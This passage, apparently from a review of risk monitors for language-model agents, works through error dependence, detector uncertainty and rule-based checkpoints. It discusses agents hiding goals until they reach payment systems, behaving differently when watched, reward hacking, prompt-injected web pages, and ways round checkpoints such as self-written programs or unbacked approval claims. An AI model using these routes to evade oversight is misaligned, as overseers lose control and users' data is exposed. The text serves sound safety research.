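An agent's tools can make mistakes, and a monitor has to combine their error rates. Suppose a redaction tool fails to remove the personal data from a file 10% of the time, and the agent runs it twice on the same file. If the failures were independent, both runs would fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again. If it always does, the risk is still 10%. A monitor with a 5% threshold that treated the failures as independent would estimate the risk at 1% and let the agent send the file.

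In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute the highest risk that any possible dependence between such errors could produce. In their main example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1.

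- If everything is independent, sensitive data from A survives with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability of a leak from A or B is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%.
- In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive, so data from A survives with probability 0.1. This also never happens at the same time as B being sensitive, so the probabilities add up to 30%.

A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would stop this email only if it used the worst case.

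The exact calculation is a linear program with one variable for each way the facts can be true or false, so its size doubles with every additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller optimisation problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the result is never below the true maximum.

On recorded command-line tasks, solving the smaller problem led to the same decisions as solving the exact one at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and took about 0.2 seconds on average. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the cases in which the exact maximum was above the threshold. However, the test used randomly generated error rates and left out tasks with more than 12 facts and rules. It also counted a decision as correct if it matched the worst-case calculation, so it measures how accurate the approximation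 is, not how many leaks the monitor would prevent.

The worst-case bound becomes less informative as a run gets longer. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of leaking something. The overall risk is 1% if the leaks all happen in the same runs, 63% if they are independent, and 100% if no two ever happen in the same run. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 1 on long runs, but say that any method without assumptions about dependence has this problem. Knowing how the steps' risks are related helps. In one test, they specified that all the input files tended to be sensitive together. Assuming independence then overstated the risk, and about 40% of the resulting blocks at a threshold of 0.2 were unnecessary.

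### Uncertain states and open choices

The trace risk of Junges and colleagues allows for noisy observations and takes the maximum over open choices. Monitors for language-model agents mostly do neither. ProbGuard and the monitor of Dhodapkar and Pishori determine a single current state and look up its risk, which is reasonable in a simulator that reports the state exactly, such as whether the stove is on.

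In an office, a predicate such as "this file is confidential" usually depends on a detector that makes errors. Suppose 20% of the files are confidential, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, an unflagged file is still confidential with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6%. A monitor that treats the detector's output as the true state would set this probability to 0. If the agent has collected ten unflagged files and they are independent, the probability that at least one is confidential is about 23%. A hidden Markov model (HMM) could represent this uncertainty by treating the detector's outputs as observations.

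Treating open choices as chance can cause much larger errors. Suppose one in a thousand web pages in the training runs contained hidden instructions from an attacker, and the agent leaked data in 40% of those cases and in no others. A Markov chain gives a risk of 0.04% for the next page, but if an attacker has chosen that page, the risk is 40%. An MDP that left the content of the page open would give a risk of 40% for every page, and any reasonable threshold would then stop the agent from using the web at all. A compromise is to restrict the probability of a malicious page to an interval, as in an interval HMM. If at most 1% of pages are assumed to be malicious, the risk is at most 0.4%, but this protects the user only if the assumption is correct.

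Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume the worst case only for the dependence between errors. They also assume that an attacker cannot make the tools fail more often, for example by writing text that a detector is bad at recognising.

An abstract state can also leave out information that affects risk. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all their tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46% risk of a violation within five steps, while one at the "critical" level had only a 30% risk. This happened because "mild" states were especially common in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Separate chains for each type of task corrected this error, but building them required a record of each task's type.

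### Hidden intentions

An agent's goals are part of its state, and no sensor measures them. Suppose that in 1% of runs an agent pursues a goal that its user would reject, but behaves exactly like an ordinary agent until it gets access to a payment system. Until then, every observation is equally likely from either kind of agent, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of such a goal at 1% however long the trace is, and in practice nobody knows that starting value. If the training runs included no payment system, the Markov chain learned from them does not include the danger.

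Signals from inside the language model might help. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether the agent's next action will be risky. The monitor combines internal activity associated with reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) with information about the situation, because the same activity can mean different things in different settings. If such a signal appeared in 80% of the runs with a bad goal and in 5% of the others, it would raise the probability of a bad goal from 1% to about 14%. Measuring these two rates would require examples in which the agent's real goal is known.

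A designer could avoid guessing at the agent's intentions by treating all of its actions as open choices in an MDP. The monitor would then report the highest risk over everything the agent could do. For an agent that can read confidential files and send emails, this risk would be close to 1 from the first step. It would depend almost entirely on the agent's permissions, not its behaviour, so a high value would be a reason to restrict those permissions rather than watch the agent more closely.

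### Agents that change

The transition probabilities of a language-model agent are specific to one language model with one set of prompts and tools. The household results for ProbGuard come from GPT-4o-mini, and a developer who switched to another model would have to record new runs. Updating the probabilities during use, as AgentGuard does, can be slow. Suppose the old language model failed in 10 of 1,000 attempts and the new one fails 5% of the time. After 100 attempts with the new one, 5 of them failures, the combined estimate is 15/1,100, or 1.4%. A test of whether the Markov model still fits could reveal the change, but it also needs data from the new language model.

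The monitor's interventions can also change the agent's behaviour. ProbGuard's chain describes an agent that has received no warnings, but a warning changes the prompt from which the language model chooses its next action. This did not stop the warnings from working in the household test, since the measured rate of unsafe runs includes their effect. An agent that behaves well only while it is monitored is a bigger problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests for the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were monitored.

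Wang and colleagues accept some of these objections. They write that predicates may miss delayed effects or other dependence on the past, and that their statistical guarantee does not cover a badly chosen set of predicates. They suggest learning the predicates and updating the model during use. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that replaces predicates with a state learned by a neural network, which avoids the manual work but makes it harder for a person to check what the state leaves out.

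Dhodapkar and Pishori tested whether the next risk level depends only on the current one, as a Markov chain requires. A statistical test rejected this, and a model that used the last two levels predicted the next one correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a model that used only the current level. They kept the simpler model because monitors based on the two models had the same detection and false-alarm rates. The result may not hold for other agents, because the type of task nearly determined the outcome in their data.

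### The case for simple rules

Preventing the customer-data leak does not require a forecast. A rule can have a memory, for instance "after reading customer records, the agent may not send external email without approval", and a program can enforce it just before the email leaves. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that blocking of this kind prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

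- Every action with an effect passes through a checkpoint.
- The checkpoint handles actions one at a time, so that each decision takes account of what has really happened so far.
- The rule rejects every action that would make the history unsafe.
- A rejected action does not take place, and neither does an action for which the check itself fails.

The history stays safe because it is safe at the start and the checkpoint allows only actions that keep it safe. This proof does not depend on transition probabilities or on the agent's intentions, so the rule stays valid when a developer replaces the language model.

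These conditions are hard to meet in practice. An agent that can write and run its own programs may reach a tool without passing the checkpoint. The checkpoint also needs the right information. In Ferrando's example, an agent that responds to computer incidents needs approval before it changes a system. The approval must come from a trusted source, because a language model's statement that an action was approved is not evidence that it was. If the record does not show which incident an approval belongs to, the agent could use an approval for one incident to act on another.

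Blocking single actions can also leave an agent unable to do its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one on agents that carry out transactions for customers. Its monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding comes from a single study, and they give the evidence for seven of the nine main claims they examined the lowest rating for certainty.

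A checkpoint cannot prevent harm that comes from doing nothing. If a robot has left the kitchen with the stove on, there is no further action to block, and a person or system has to turn the stove off in time. A forecast has a clear advantage in such cases if its model is good enough and the warning comes early enough for the response to work.
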